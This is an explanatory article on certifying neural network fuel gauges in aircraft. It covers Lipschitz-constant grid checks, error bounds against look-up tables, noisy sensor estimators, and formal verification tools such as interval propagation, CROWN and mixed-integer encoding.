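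He mentions some ways to reduce the computation. An engineer who refines the grid can reuse the outputs already calculated, and can refine only some of the axes. The engineer can also skip the means and add the margin to the highest and lowest outputs on the entire grid, which gives a slightly wider bound. In that version the engineer may as well measure from the nearest corner, because every point in a cell is within half the cell's diagonal of one. For three equally spaced inputs, that distance is 0.87Δ instead of 1.12Δ.

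### A separate constant for each cell

A larger saving comes from calculating K separately for each cell. An S-shaped activation function is steep only near zero, and within a small cell most neurons are on the flat parts of their curves. Zakrzewski replaces γ'max by the steepest slope γ'ₖ that neuron k can reach inside the cell:

K(cell) = Σₖ γ'ₖ·|wₖ|·‖vₖ‖.

He doesn't explain how to find γ'ₖ, but it is simple. Across the cell, the neuron's sum stays within ½ Σᵢ |vₖᵢ|·Δᵢ of its value at the centre, where vₖᵢ is the weight on input i and Δᵢ is the spacing on that axis. If this range of possible sums includes zero, γ'ₖ is γ'max. Otherwise, it is the slope at the end of the range nearer zero.

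For the spike, the same 101 tests now prove that the error is negligible in 99 of the 100 cells. In the cell from 0.49 to 0.50, for example, the first neuron's sum runs from −29 to −9. Even at −9, the hyperbolic tangent has a slope of 0.00000006, and the second neuron is flatter still. The cell's constant K is about 0.0012, so its margin is 0.000006 points. The exception is the cell from 0.50 to 0.51, where both neurons' sums pass through zero and K is still 40,000.

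The engineer then needs to refine only that cell. Splitting it into ten takes nine more tests, and the one at x = 0.505 shows the error of 15.2 points.

Refinement can also show that a network is acceptable. If the output weights were 0.55 and −0.55, the bump would peak at a harmless 0.84 points. The coarse grid would still give a margin of 11 points in that cell, and the crude limit of 1.1 would be slightly too high to show that the network is acceptable. Splitting the cell into a hundred parts with 99 more tests reduces the margin to 0.11 and proves that the error stays below 0.95. This takes 200 tests in total, whereas a grid this fine over the whole domain would take 10,001.

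With more inputs, the saving is smaller than in this example. A neuron's sum is zero along a line when there are two inputs, on a plane when there are three, and so on, so its steep region is a band across the domain. With five inputs and 100 cells per axis, even a band one cell thick contains 100 million cells, and halving the spacing splits each into 32. Refining only the bad cells delays the exponential growth but does not remove it. Zakrzewski also tightens the bounds by using the network's gradient at the corners, which matters most for error bounds.

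### Networks built from polynomials

*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the approach to multilayer polynomial neural networks, which use polynomials where Zakrzewski's original network uses S-shaped curves. Like his network, they are meant to replace look-up tables. The method again gives guaranteed bounds on the output and the error for all possible inputs.

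A polynomial network has a useful Lipschitz constant only inside a bounded box of inputs, and the software has to keep the inputs there. The slope of a hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1, but the slope of x² is 2x, which grows without bound, so no single K works for all inputs. On the interval from 0 to 1, however, the slope of x² is at most 2. The crude limit no longer applies either, because a polynomial's output is unbounded.

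The methods became the basis of a software tool, and Hull and colleagues reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was qualifying it for verifying networks in safety-critical flight control. It is unclear whether the FAA finished qualifying it.

### How close K can come to the true slope

A smaller K is worth some effort because halving it lets the engineer double the spacing between test points. Doubling the spacing cuts the number of tests to about one eighth for three inputs and one thirty-second for five.

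The easiest way to tighten the bound is to use the fact that an S-shaped curve never slopes downwards, which the neuron formula leaves out. In the spike example, as x increases, the first neuron can therefore only raise the error and the second can only lower it, each by at most 20,000 points per unit. Their effects can't add up to 40,000, so K = 20,000 is sound and only 7 per cent above the true maximum.

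The same idea works for any number of inputs. Each neuron contributes its vector wₖ·vₖ to the network's gradient, multiplied by a slope between 0 and γ'max. The gradient can therefore never be longer than γ'max times the longest sum of any subset of these vectors. This limit is never larger than the one from the neuron formula or either matrix version. For 20 neurons, a computer can check all 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets in seconds.

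With 100 neurons there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try. *Longest vector sum* is a standard hard problem, and the difficulty carries over to Lipschitz constants. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can do it for every such network in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. Approximating the constant can also be hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that, under a somewhat stronger assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonably close estimate for some common ways of measuring distance.

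These results describe the worst case as networks grow, and they are less discouraging for a fuel gauge than they sound. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) traces the difficulty to the number of inputs. Under the same assumption, the running time of any exact method must be a power of the network's size, with an exponent that grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The exponent can therefore be small when there are few inputs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026), which extends the hardness results to networks restricted to convex functions, cites algorithms that find the longest vector sum in time proportional to p^(n−1) for p vectors with n coordinates. With 100 neurons, that is on the order of 10,000 steps for three inputs and 10²² for twelve, the number of inputs in the fuel gauge that Sidrane and colleagues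 built.

Their gauge also has three hidden layers, and depth makes K harder to bound. The obvious method is to calculate a constant for each layer and multiply the constants. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the trivial bound and describes the usual intuition that it is loose if nothing restricted the weights in training. The bound assumes that the direction in which one layer stretches its input most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most.

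The best-known improvement is LipSDP, from 2019. It uses the fact that when a neuron's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than the steepest slope allows. It then solves a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem, to find the smallest K that these limits on all the neurons together imply. This works for tanh networks as well as ReLU ones.

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) compared such estimates with exact values. Its program divides the input space into regions, calculates an upper limit on the slope in each and keeps splitting the region with the highest limit. It discards any region whose limit is below a slope already found elsewhere. It handles ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces, but not the smooth curves of Zakrzewski's networks. The table shows results for three ReLU networks trained on public datasets.

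| Network | Product of layers | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone: 9 inputs, 32 hidden neurons | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Wine quality: 11 inputs, 24 hidden neurons | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Bike sharing: 13 inputs, 44 hidden neurons | 30,848 | 5,895 (too low) | 10,802 | 11 hours |

Multiplying the layers' individual bounds overstated the constant by a factor of 1.3 to 3.4. LipSDP's estimate was very close to the exact value for the first two networks. For a larger wine network with 48 hidden neurons, the exact calculation had not finished after 12 hours.

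LipSDP's upper bound of 5,895 for the bike-sharing network is below the true constant of 10,802, so any proof that used it in a safety case would be invalid. The same variant also gave a bound below the true value for the smaller wine network, 1.30, so the table shows a more cautious variant for that network. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) mentions known counterexamples to the original, most ambitious form of LipSDP, and avoids them by requiring a certain matrix to be diagonal. An engineer would need to use this restricted form and also check that the optimisation had converged.

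LipSDP also becomes slow for deep networks because its optimisation problem grows with every layer. According to a review in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a successor called ECLipsE avoids this and gives nearly as tight bounds, while its faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, usually gives looser ones.

These methods give one constant for all inputs. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) instead calculate a constant for a chosen region, as Zakrzewski's per-cell formula does for a single hidden layer. Their algorithm works one layer at a time. It bounds the range of every neuron's input, calculates how steep the neuron can be over that range, and solves a small optimisation problem whose result is used at the next layer. The computing time grows only in proportion to the depth. As the region shrinks, the constant approaches the true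 slope at the region's centre. The regions are balls, but a box-shaped cell fits inside a ball whose radius is half the cell's diagonal. Because the optimisation software can fail, Xu and Sivaranjani check that each solution meets the condition that makes it valid. If it doesn't, they use a looser variant, and as a last resort one with an explicit formula.

How much a local constant helps depends on the network. Splittgerber calculated a local constant for a wine-quality network with a different piecewise-linear activation function. Restricting each of the 11 inputs to between −0.1 and 0.1 lowered the constant only from 4.23 to 3.32, but cut the computing time from over six minutes to five seconds.

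Some methods estimate K by sampling slopes. The survey *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) includes statistical sampling among the main approaches. Sampling is quick, but the steepest slope in a sample is only a lower limit on K, and a proof needs an upper limit. In the spike example, the steepest slope at any of the 101 test points is 0.0012 points per unit. An engineer who used that value as K would conclude that the error is practically zero everywhere.

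## Bounding the error against a trusted reference

A value bound can hold even when the network's output is wrong. If a fuel gauge always showed 50 per cent, its output would never change, so K would be zero and a single test would prove that every reading lies between empty and full. Yet the gauge could be wrong by up to 50 percentage points. To rule out spurious readings, an engineer has to compare the network f with a reference function φ, which gives the right output for every input, and bound the error e(x) = f(x) − φ(x) over the whole input domain.

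Zakrzewski's 1999 patent treats the value bound and the error bound as separate questions. The value bound matters to other software that takes the reading as an input and may not handle a number outside the expected range. The error bound determines whether the network can replace the table. Zakrzewski assumes that φ is an already validated look-up table and that the engineer can calculate φ(x) for any x in the domain.

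### Adding the two growth rates

The simplest error bound reuses the method for value bounds. If the network's output changes at a rate of at most K_f and the table's at a rate of at most K_φ, the error changes at a rate of at most K_f + K_φ. The abstract of Zakrzewski's 2001 paper outlines this method, which evaluates the error on a uniform grid and then uses the maximum growth rates of both functions to bound the error between grid points.

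This bound is valid but looser than it needs to be. Suppose the only input is fuel height, scaled from 0 to 1, and the output is the contents of the tank in per cent. The table rises from 0 to 100, so the table and any network that copies it must each have a steepest slope of at least 100 points per unit. K_f + K_φ is therefore at least 200, even for a perfect copy. With test points 0.01 apart, the margin is 200 × 0.005 = 1 percentage point, which is the entire allowance in the spike example.

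The sum is so large because it covers the case where the network rises while the table falls. A well-trained network rises where the table rises, so their slopes nearly cancel in the error.

### Using the slope of the error

Zakrzewski's second procedure takes advantage of this cancellation. At each test point, the engineer calculates the error and also its gradient, which is the list of its slopes along the input axes. The network's gradient is

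f′(x) = Σₖ wₖ·γ′(vₖ·x + bₖ)·vₖ.

For a tanh neuron, the slope γ′ is one minus the square of the neuron's output, so the gradient takes little extra computation. At a corner of a table cell, the table's slope along an axis is the difference between two neighbouring entries divided by their spacing. This slope can jump from one cell to the next, so the engineer works inside one cell at a time, and the test grid has to include all the table's grid lines.

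Slopes at the corners are not enough, because the error could be flat there and steep in the middle. The engineer also needs a limit on how fast the slope can change, which is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient:

‖f′(x) − f′(z)‖ ≤ K′f·‖x − z‖.

As in the derivation of K, moving the input from z to x changes the sum inside neuron k by at most ‖vₖ‖·‖x − z‖. The slope of the neuron's activation curve changes by at most γ″max times as much, where γ″max is the largest size of the curve's second derivative. In the gradient, that slope multiplies the vector wₖ·vₖ, whose length is |wₖ|·‖vₖ‖. Adding up the neurons gives

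K′f = γ″max·Σₖ |wₖ|·‖vₖ‖².

The value of γ″max is 4√3/9 (about 0.77) for the hyperbolic tangent and √3/18 (about 0.096) for the logistic function. The patent uses a slightly tighter bound, which adds the neurons' contributions separately for each input axis and then takes the length of the resulting vector. For two neurons with separate inputs and all weights equal to 1, this gives 1.41·γ″max instead of 2·γ″max.

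The table needs a similar constant, K′φ. With one input, the table follows a straight line inside each cell, so K′φ is zero. With two inputs, the slope along one axis can change as x moves along the other. If the four corner entries are Φ₀₀, Φ₁₀, Φ₀₁ and Φ₁₁, it changes at the rate

(Φ₁₁ − Φ₁₀ − Φ₀₁ + Φ₀₀)/(Δ₁·Δ₂).

With more inputs, each pair of axes has such a rate. Zakrzewski takes the largest magnitude of each rate over the corners of the cell, arranges these values in a matrix, and uses the matrix's Frobenius norm as a single constant.

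Now consider a point x at distance D from one corner of its cell. Along the straight line from that corner to x, the error starts at a known value, e(corner), and with a known slope, g. The slope can increase at a rate of at most K′f + K′φ, so

e(x) ≤ e(corner) + g·D + ½(K′f + K′φ)·D².

This is the formula for how far a car can have travelled, given its starting speed and its greatest acceleration. Averaging it over all the corners gives the upper bound for the cell:

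e(x) ≤ ē + Gmax·Dmax + ½(K′f + K′φ)·D⁽²⁾max.

Here ē is the mean error at the corners, Gmax is the steepest rise of the error from any corner into the cell, and Dmax is the same mean distance as in the value bound. D⁽²⁾max is the largest mean squared distance from a point in the cell to the corners, which equals half the sum of the squared spacings. The lower bound uses the steepest fall instead of the steepest rise and subtracts the last term.

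With several inputs, only the directions that lead into the cell count towards Gmax. At each corner, the engineer flips the signs of the gradient components where needed, so that a positive component means the error rises going into the cell. The engineer then sets the negative components to zero and takes the length of the resulting vector. If the error falls in every inward direction, this gives a slope of zero, which is safe, although the patent gives a tighter value for this case.

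### How much it saves

With one input again and test points 0.01 apart, Dmax is 0.005. If the slope of the error at the test points is at most 2 percentage points per unit in either direction, the slope term is 2 × 0.005 = 0.01. D⁽²⁾max is half of 0.01², or 0.00005, so if K′f + K′φ = 400, the curvature term is ½ × 400 × 0.00005 = 0.01. The total margin is 0.02 percentage points, compared with 1 percentage point when we add the growth rates. Halving the spacing reduces the margin to 0.0075 percentage points, because the slope term halves and the curvature term falls to a quarter.

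The saving is larger with more inputs. The table below shows how many test points it takes to reach a margin of 0.1 points with the same constants. (In practice a few more would be necessary to line the grid up with the table's.)

| Inputs | Adding the growth rates (K_f + K_φ = 200) | Using the slope of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 39 |
| 3 | 11 billion | 330,000 |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5.6 billion |

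At a microsecond per test, the five-input check would take more than 8,000 years using the growth rates, but about an hour and a half using the slope of the error, or perhaps three hours including the gradients. The number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the better bound allows only a few more.

Zakrzewski describes smaller grids. In his 2004 application, he says that the deterministic check of a fuel gauge typically uses one to ten million test points. His example of a coarse grid has 20 intervals on each of five axes, which makes 4.08 million points. At his assumed speed of 20 million evaluations per second, checking them takes a fifth of a second. With the constants used above, however, that grid would leave a margin of 1.4 percentage points.

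His networks may have been smoother than this example or had fewer inputs, but it is hard to tell because the patent contains no worked example of a network. The abstracts of his 2001 and 2002 papers contain no numerical results either, although he promises guaranteed upper bounds on the error in the later one. The published grid sizes show that the method was computationally feasible for fuel gauges, but they do not show how tight its bounds were.

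### What the curvature term does to a spike

The corner slopes are negligible on both sides of the hidden spike, so the bound also needs K′f. With the spike's weights, K′f, the gradient's constant, is 0.77 × (10 × 2,000² + 10 × 2,000²), or about 62 million. With a spacing of 0.01, the margin is about 1,540 percentage points, so verification correctly fails.

This margin is much worse than the 200 points from the first method. K′f depends on the squares of the input weights, so a network with large weights has a very large curvature constant. The second method's curvature term shrinks with the square of the grid spacing, so it gives a smaller margin than the first only when the grid is fine enough. For the spike, in cells where the corner slopes are negligible, this happens at a spacing of about 0.0013, which is roughly the spike's width.

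Both bounds are valid, so the computer can calculate both in every cell and keep the tighter one. It can also calculate a separate K′f for each cell, as it does for K, by replacing γ″max with the largest second derivative that each neuron reaches in that cell. The curvature term then almost vanishes in most cells of the spike example.

### A network that reads noisy sensors

So far, the network has received the same inputs as the table. The harder case is an estimator, a network that infers the fuel quantity directly from the signals of several sensors. The patent's example uses pressures, temperature, acceleration and the travel times of ultrasonic pulses. In *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, Zakrzewski (2002) converts this case into the comparison with a table over a box.

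The conversion is necessary because the valid sensor signals fill only part of a box. Suppose two sensors measure the same fuel height. Apart from noise, they always agree, so the valid pairs of readings lie close to the diagonal of a square. A grid over the whole square would mostly test pairs that disagree, such as "full" and "empty", which occur only when a sensor has failed. Nobody trained the network for these pairs, and they have no correct fuel quantity.

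A valid set of noisy readings has no certain right answer either, because slightly different quantities of fuel, with slightly different noise, can produce exactly the same readings. The trained network outputs something close to the best statistical compromise between those quantities, but the engineer has no independent list of these compromises to check the network against.

Zakrzewski therefore places the grid over the physical state x of the tank. The patent's five state variables, such as the attitude angles and the height of the fuel, can vary independently, so they do fill a box. A computer model of the tank supplies two functions of the state: φ(x), the true quantity of fuel, and ψ(x), the readings that perfect sensors would give. Real sensors add noise ζ, so the network receives ψ(x) + ζ and the error is

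e = f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x).

This can also reduce the number of inputs the grid must cover. With 20 intervals per axis, a grid over five state variables has 4.08 million points, while one over twelve sensor signals would have 7 × 10¹⁵.

The engineer then splits the error into two parts:

e = [f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))] + [f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)].

The second part is the error without noise. It compares two functions of x, the composite F(x) = f(ψ(x)) and the reference φ(x), so the cell method applies to it. If the state moves by some distance, the readings move by at most K_ψ times that distance, and the network's output by at most K_f times as much again. The composite therefore has the constant

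K_F = K_f·K_ψ.

The patent's method stores ψ as one look-up table per sensor. It calculates each table's constant within the cell, and K_ψ is the square root of the sum of the squares of these constants.

The error bound also needs a limit on how fast the slope of F can change:

K′F = K_f·K′ψ + K′f·K_ψ².

The first term allows for changes in the slopes of the sensor tables and the second for changes in the slope of the network. The rest of the method is the same as before, with K′F in place of K′f.

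### Noise that a finer grid cannot remove

The first part of the error is the effect of the noise, which cannot exceed K_f·ζmax. The engineer finds ζmax by squaring the largest noise each sensor may have, adding the squares and taking the square root. The noise term widens the error bound on both sides. It does not depend on the spacing of the test points, so a finer grid does not reduce it. If the allowed error is one point and the noise term is 1.2 points, verification will fail however many tests the engineer runs.

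One might hope to ignore the noise if it is small, but a made-up gauge shows why this is unsafe. It has two sensors that both read the level x on a scale from 0 to 1, with noise of up to 0.005 in either direction. We compare two estimators, which are linear to keep the arithmetic simple:

- f₁ = 50z₁ + 50z₂
- f₂ = 600z₁ − 500z₂

Without noise, both sensors read x and both estimators give the correct percentage, 100x, so checking every noise-free state would find no error in either. But if the first sensor reads 0.005 too high and the second 0.005 too low, f₂ is wrong by 600 × 0.005 + 500 × 0.005 = 5.5 points. These inputs are valid, so the reading is spurious. The error of f₁ never exceeds 0.5 points.

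The noise term distinguishes f₁ from f₂. ζmax is 0.005 × √2, or about 0.0071. The constant K_f is 71 for f₁ and 781 for f₂, so the noise terms are 0.5 and 5.52 points, almost exactly the true worst cases. The composite constant is less accurate. For f₂, K_F is 781 × 1.41, or about 1,100, but the composite's true slope is 100. The product can't reflect that the two sensors move together and their effects nearly cancel.

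The patent deliberately uses the worst possible noise rather than its statistics, so averaging sensor readings doesn't reduce the noise term. If nine sensors measured the same level and the network took their mean, independent random errors would largely cancel, and the typical error would be a third of a single sensor's. But in the worst case, all nine are off by 0.005 in the same direction, and the noise term is still 0.5 points. To reduce it, an engineer would need better sensors, a network less sensitive to them, or a tighter estimate of K_f.

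The readings also limit how accurate any fixed network can be. If two states in the box produce the same readings but their fuel quantities differ by three points, the network must be wrong by at least 1.5 points for one of them. The same is true if the readings differ by little enough that noise can make them equal. In either case, the error bound correctly does not fall below 1.5 points.

The guarantee applies only if the true state is in the box and every reading is within the noise limits of ψ(x). An estimator's software can't move an out-of-range state back into the box, as table software does with its inputs, because it receives only the sensor signals.

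The transients that limit single-snapshot gauges in *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network* also limit the proof. Two angles and a height can describe only a flat fuel surface. While the fuel sloshes, the readings may match no state in the box, and then the proof doesn't cover the network's output.

### If the table is certifiable, is the network?

The error bound completes Zakrzewski's argument that a fixed network should be no harder to certify than a table. The argument has the following steps:

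1. A fixed network, like a table, calculates its output from stored numbers by simple, repeatable arithmetic.
2. The output depends only on those numbers, so it does not matter how training arrived at them.
3. The only difference that matters for certification is that an engineer can read a table's output limits from its entries.
4. The procedures above supply the missing limits for the network, and also bound its distance from the table.
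5. The table is valid.
6. A network that stays close enough to a valid table is valid too.

The comparison with a table's arithmetic is sound for a fixed network, except that Zakrzewski's proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. He says certification should address rounding but does not expect it to be a major issue, because the calculations are mostly additions and multiplications on matrices of moderate size.

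The claim about training holds for the bounds because they use only the finished weights and the values and slopes at the test points. The check would also detect overtraining, because an overtrained network has large errors between its training examples.

An engineer can leave training out of the verification only if a reference gives the right answer at any input. Zakrzewski assumes that a computer model can generate training and test points at will. A network that recognises runways in photographs has no such reference, because nobody has a formula for the right answer to every possible image. Its training and test examples are the main evidence of what it ought to do, so an engineer can't ignore them. Even for a fuel gauge, training matters in practice, because a network with large weights may be impossible to verify with a practical number of grid points.

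The third step seems too strong. A table also has the advantage that an engineer can correct a wrong entry and affect only the cells around it. Changing one weight of a network can alter its output everywhere, so the engineer has to repeat the whole check. However, the limits read from a table's entries are only value bounds and don't show that the table matches the real tank between its entries. Engineers accept that gap because they know how tables behave and can make the grid finer.

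The procedures supply the missing bounds if there are few enough inputs. The patent's description also sensibly requires the error bounds to lie in a sufficiently small range around zero.

The proof assumes that the table is valid and can't test that assumption. If the tank model omits a part that displaces fuel, the network and the table can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The assumption is easiest to accept when the network replaces a table already in service. For an estimator, φ and ψ may exist only in a simulation, and Zakrzewski concedes that the simulation might need to be certified together with the physical sensors. He suggests widening the noise limits to cover inaccuracies in the simulated sensor readings, which increases the noise term but doesn't address errors in φ.

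The need for a valid table also limits what the network saves. The aircraft no longer has to store the table entries, but engineers still have to compute and check 3.2 million of them for a five-input table for φ, and as many again for each sensor in ψ.

The last step, inferring that the network is valid because it is close to the table, works for accuracy if the engineer adds the table's error to the network's deviation from the table. If the table is within 0.7 points of the truth and the network is within 0.3 points of the table, the network is within one point of the truth. If the table's error already equals the total allowed, there is no room for the network to deviate from the table.

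However, two functions can be close in value and still differ greatly in slope. A ripple of 0.02 points that repeats every 0.001 units of x would hardly affect a fuel display, but its slope reaches about 126 points per unit. A slope that large could matter to software that calculates how fast the reading is changing. Hull and colleagues list model-based control and diagnosis among the uses of such networks, and both may depend on rates of change. Zakrzewski's second procedure calculates what an engineer needs to rule out such a ripple. In the one-input example, the slope of the error is at most 2 at the test points and changes at a rate of at most 400, and every input is within 0.005 of a test point. The slope of the error is therefore at most 2 + 400 × 0.005 = 4 points per unit everywhere.

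## Tighter bounds from formal verification tools

Zakrzewski's grid method evaluates a network at the corners of a cell and uses a limit on the network's slope to bound the output inside the cell. Formal verification tools analyze the whole cell at once. They start with the range of each input, compute which values each neuron can take over those ranges, and carry the result through to the output. They don't need test points for this, although many run some anyway to look for errors.

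A network with two ReLU neurons is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the error of a fuel gauge, in percentage points, over a cell that runs from x = 0 to x = 3 is

e(x) = 10·z₁ − 20·z₂, where z₁ = max(0, x − 1) and z₂ = max(0, x − 2).

The error is zero up to x = 1, rises to 10 points at x = 2 and returns to zero at x = 3, so tests at the two corners show no error. The grid method's constant K is 10 + 20 = 30 points per unit. The method's margin is 30 × 1.5 = 45 points, so it can prove only that the error lies between −45 and +45.

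### Intervals

The simplest method these tools use is interval propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit at each step of the network. Over the cell, x − 1 runs from −1 to 2, so z₁ lies between 0 and 2. x − 2 runs from −2 to 1, so z₂ lies between 0 and 1. The error is therefore at least 10·0 − 20·1 = −20 and at most 10·2 − 20·0 = 20. Computing both limits takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

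Interval propagation works just as well for S-shaped curves. For a tanh network with unlimited inputs, it gives Zakrzewski's crude limit, the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. Over small cells, its bounds are much tighter. In the hidden-spike example, it proves the error negligible in the same 99 cells as Zakrzewski's per-cell constants, and in the remaining cell it gives ±20 points instead of ±200.

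The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although they have the same input. An error of 20 would require both z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, but z₁ is 2 only at x = 3, and z₂ is 0 only up to x = 2. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives a simpler example. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always zero. In a network with several layers, this loss of precision accumulates.

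### Linear bounds on each neuron

To keep track of the shared input, tools bound each neuron by straight-line formulas instead of fixed numbers. Suppose the sum h that enters a ReLU neuron can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The neuron's output z then lies on or below the straight line that joins the ends of its graph:

z ≤ u·(h − l)/(u − l).

The neuron's output also lies on or above the line α·h, for any α between 0 and 1. If the range of h does not include zero, no approximation is needed, because the neuron outputs either zero or h over the whole range.

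In the example, the first formula gives z₁ ≤ 2x/3 and the second gives z₂ ≥ α(x − 2). The error is therefore at most

10·(2x/3) − 20·α(x − 2).

With α = 0, this reaches 20 at x = 3, which is no better than the intervals. With α = 1/3, the terms in x cancel and leave 40/3, or about 13.3. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of −6.7. The true range is 0 to 10.

For a deeper network, a tool can start at the output and substitute these formulas backwards, one layer at a time, until only the inputs are left. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools, including α,β-CROWN, which also searches for good values of α by gradient ascent. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early makes the bound looser but not wrong.

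An S-shaped curve needs slightly different lines. PyRAT, a tool from the French research organisation CEA, draws a line between the two ends of the curve, then shifts one copy up and another down until the curve fits between the two parallel lines. The gap between them shrinks quickly as the range of the neuron's sum narrows.

PyRAT can also store each value as a sum of shared terms, a form called a zonotope. This helps when a property compares two outputs. Lemesle and colleagues give the example y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁, where ε₀ and ε₁ each range from −1 to 1. The separate ranges, −7 to 3 for y₀ and −3 to 3 for y₁, don't settle whether y₀ can exceed y₁. But y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2, which is never positive, so y₀ cannot exceed y₁.

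### Splitting a region

If the bound is too loose to decide the question, the tool can use branch and bound, which splits the region in two and bounds each part. It sets aside any part whose bound is within the allowance and keeps splitting the others.

In the example, one cut at x = 1.5 is enough to recover the true range of the error, 0 to 10. In the left half, x − 2 is always negative, so z₂ is exactly zero, and the linear bounds put the error between 0 and 5. In the right half, x − 1 is always positive, so z₁ is exactly x − 1. Only z₂ still needs approximate lines, and with α = 1/2 they put the error between 0 and 10. Interval propagation after the same cut would still give a range of −15 to 20 in the right half.

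Halving the range of every input divides a region with n inputs into 2ⁿ parts, so this method has the same weakness as refining a grid. A tool can instead split on a neuron, treating "x − 2 is negative" and "x − 2 is positive" as two cases. The number of cases then depends on the number of neurons rather than inputs. The fuel gauge that Sidrane and colleagues built has 108 hidden neurons, which could in principle be on or off in 2¹⁰⁸ (about 3 × 10³²) combinations. Splitting is practical only because good bounds eliminate most combinations before the tool examines them.

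### Exact encoding

A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so one can describe it exactly with linear inequalities and some variables that must be 0 or 1. A problem of this form, with a linear quantity to maximise, is a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, and commercial solvers for it have existed for decades. The encoding gives each neuron a switch δ and four conditions:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ h
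- z ≤ u·δ
- z ≤ h − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third condition forces z to be zero, and the second then requires the sum h to be zero or negative. If δ = 1, the second and fourth conditions force z to equal h.

In the example, the solver maximises 10·z₁ − 20·z₂ over x and the two switches. With both switches off, x is at most 1 and the error is 0. With only the first on, x is between 1 and 2 and the error is 10(x − 1), which peaks at 10. No input turns on only the second, because x would have to be both at most 1 and at least 2. With both on, x is between 2 and 3 and the error is 30 − 10x, which also peaks at 10, so the maximum is exactly 10.

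An exact solver normally starts by letting the switches take fractional values, which in this example gives 13.3 again. It then fixes them one at a time where it needs to, rather than trying every combination. So it also uses branch and bound with linear bounds.

Zakrzewski's S-shaped neurons don't fit this encoding because they have no straight pieces. The usual remedy is to replace each curve with several straight pieces. For a network with one hidden layer, this changes the output by at most Σₖ |wₖ|·eₖ, where eₖ is the largest gap between neuron k's curve and its pieces. The tool adds this amount to the bound.

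More pieces make the gaps smaller but the program slower. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the total number of pieces and divides them among the neurons to minimize the overall error limit. In tests on networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters and learned activation curves, this consistently gave narrower output bounds than giving every neuron the same number of pieces. According to the paper, up to five pieces per neuron approximate the standard S-shaped curves well.

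### Complete tools

A tool is complete if, given unlimited time, it always either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. A tool that only propagates intervals is sound but incomplete, because it often has to return "unknown". PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks when it uses branch and bound, although in practice it can run out of time.

For smooth networks, splitting the inputs is a nearly complete method, like refining a grid. The tool can keep splitting forever only if the worst error exactly equals the allowance.

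A complete verifier can take a very long time. Lemesle and colleagues note that computing a ReLU network's exact set of outputs is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It left 2,994 undecided, including 14 per cent of those about one classifier. An engineer who needs answers for many regions would therefore run the faster methods first and use the exact solver only for the regions they leave undecided.

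### A fuel gauge checked against its sensor model

Sidrane and colleagues applied exact encoding to the problem that Zakrzewski's grid method for estimators was designed to solve. They put the sensors, the network and the error into one mixed-integer program, and used a solver to search for the tank state and sensor noise that make the error largest.

The state consists of the fuel mass, the roll and pitch of the aircraft and the ambient air pressure. A forward model turns this state into sensor readings. Each of the nine pressure sensors reads

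p = max(h_f − h_s, 0)·ρa/c + P_a + ν,

where h_f is the height of the fuel surface, h_s is the height of the sensor, ρ is the density of the fuel, a is the acceleration, c is a scaling factor, P_a is the ambient pressure and ν is noise. A sensor above the fuel reads only ambient pressure and noise. The sensor heights and the three acceleration readings also involve sines, cosines and products.

A mixed-integer linear program can't contain these curves, so Sidrane and colleagues enclosed each one between an upper and a lower chain of straight lines. For x² between 1 and 15, for instance, five lines below and four above stay close to the curve, with a gap of at most 2 per cent of the function's range. The enclosure allows every reading the forward model can produce and a few it can't. The solver's maximum can therefore be higher than the true worst error but never lower.

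Including the sensor equations in a mixed-integer program removes much of the looseness in Zakrzewski's treatment of estimators, which ignores that sensor readings move together. For the two-sensor gauge f₂ = 600z₁ − 500z₂, the program would contain z₁ = x + ζ₁ and z₂ = x + ζ₂, so the solver would find the true worst error of 5.5 points directly.

The study still uses cells because the fuel heights come from look-up tables, which divide the tank's states into 7,488 of them. But the solver bounds the error over each whole cell, without extrapolating from the corners. Building the program took several minutes, so building it again for every cell would have taken days. Sidrane and colleagues therefore built it once for the whole domain, then copied it and narrowed the limits for each cell. They also gave the solver the largest error found by random sampling in the cell, so that it could ignore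 anything smaller. This made the solver up to 16 per cent faster.

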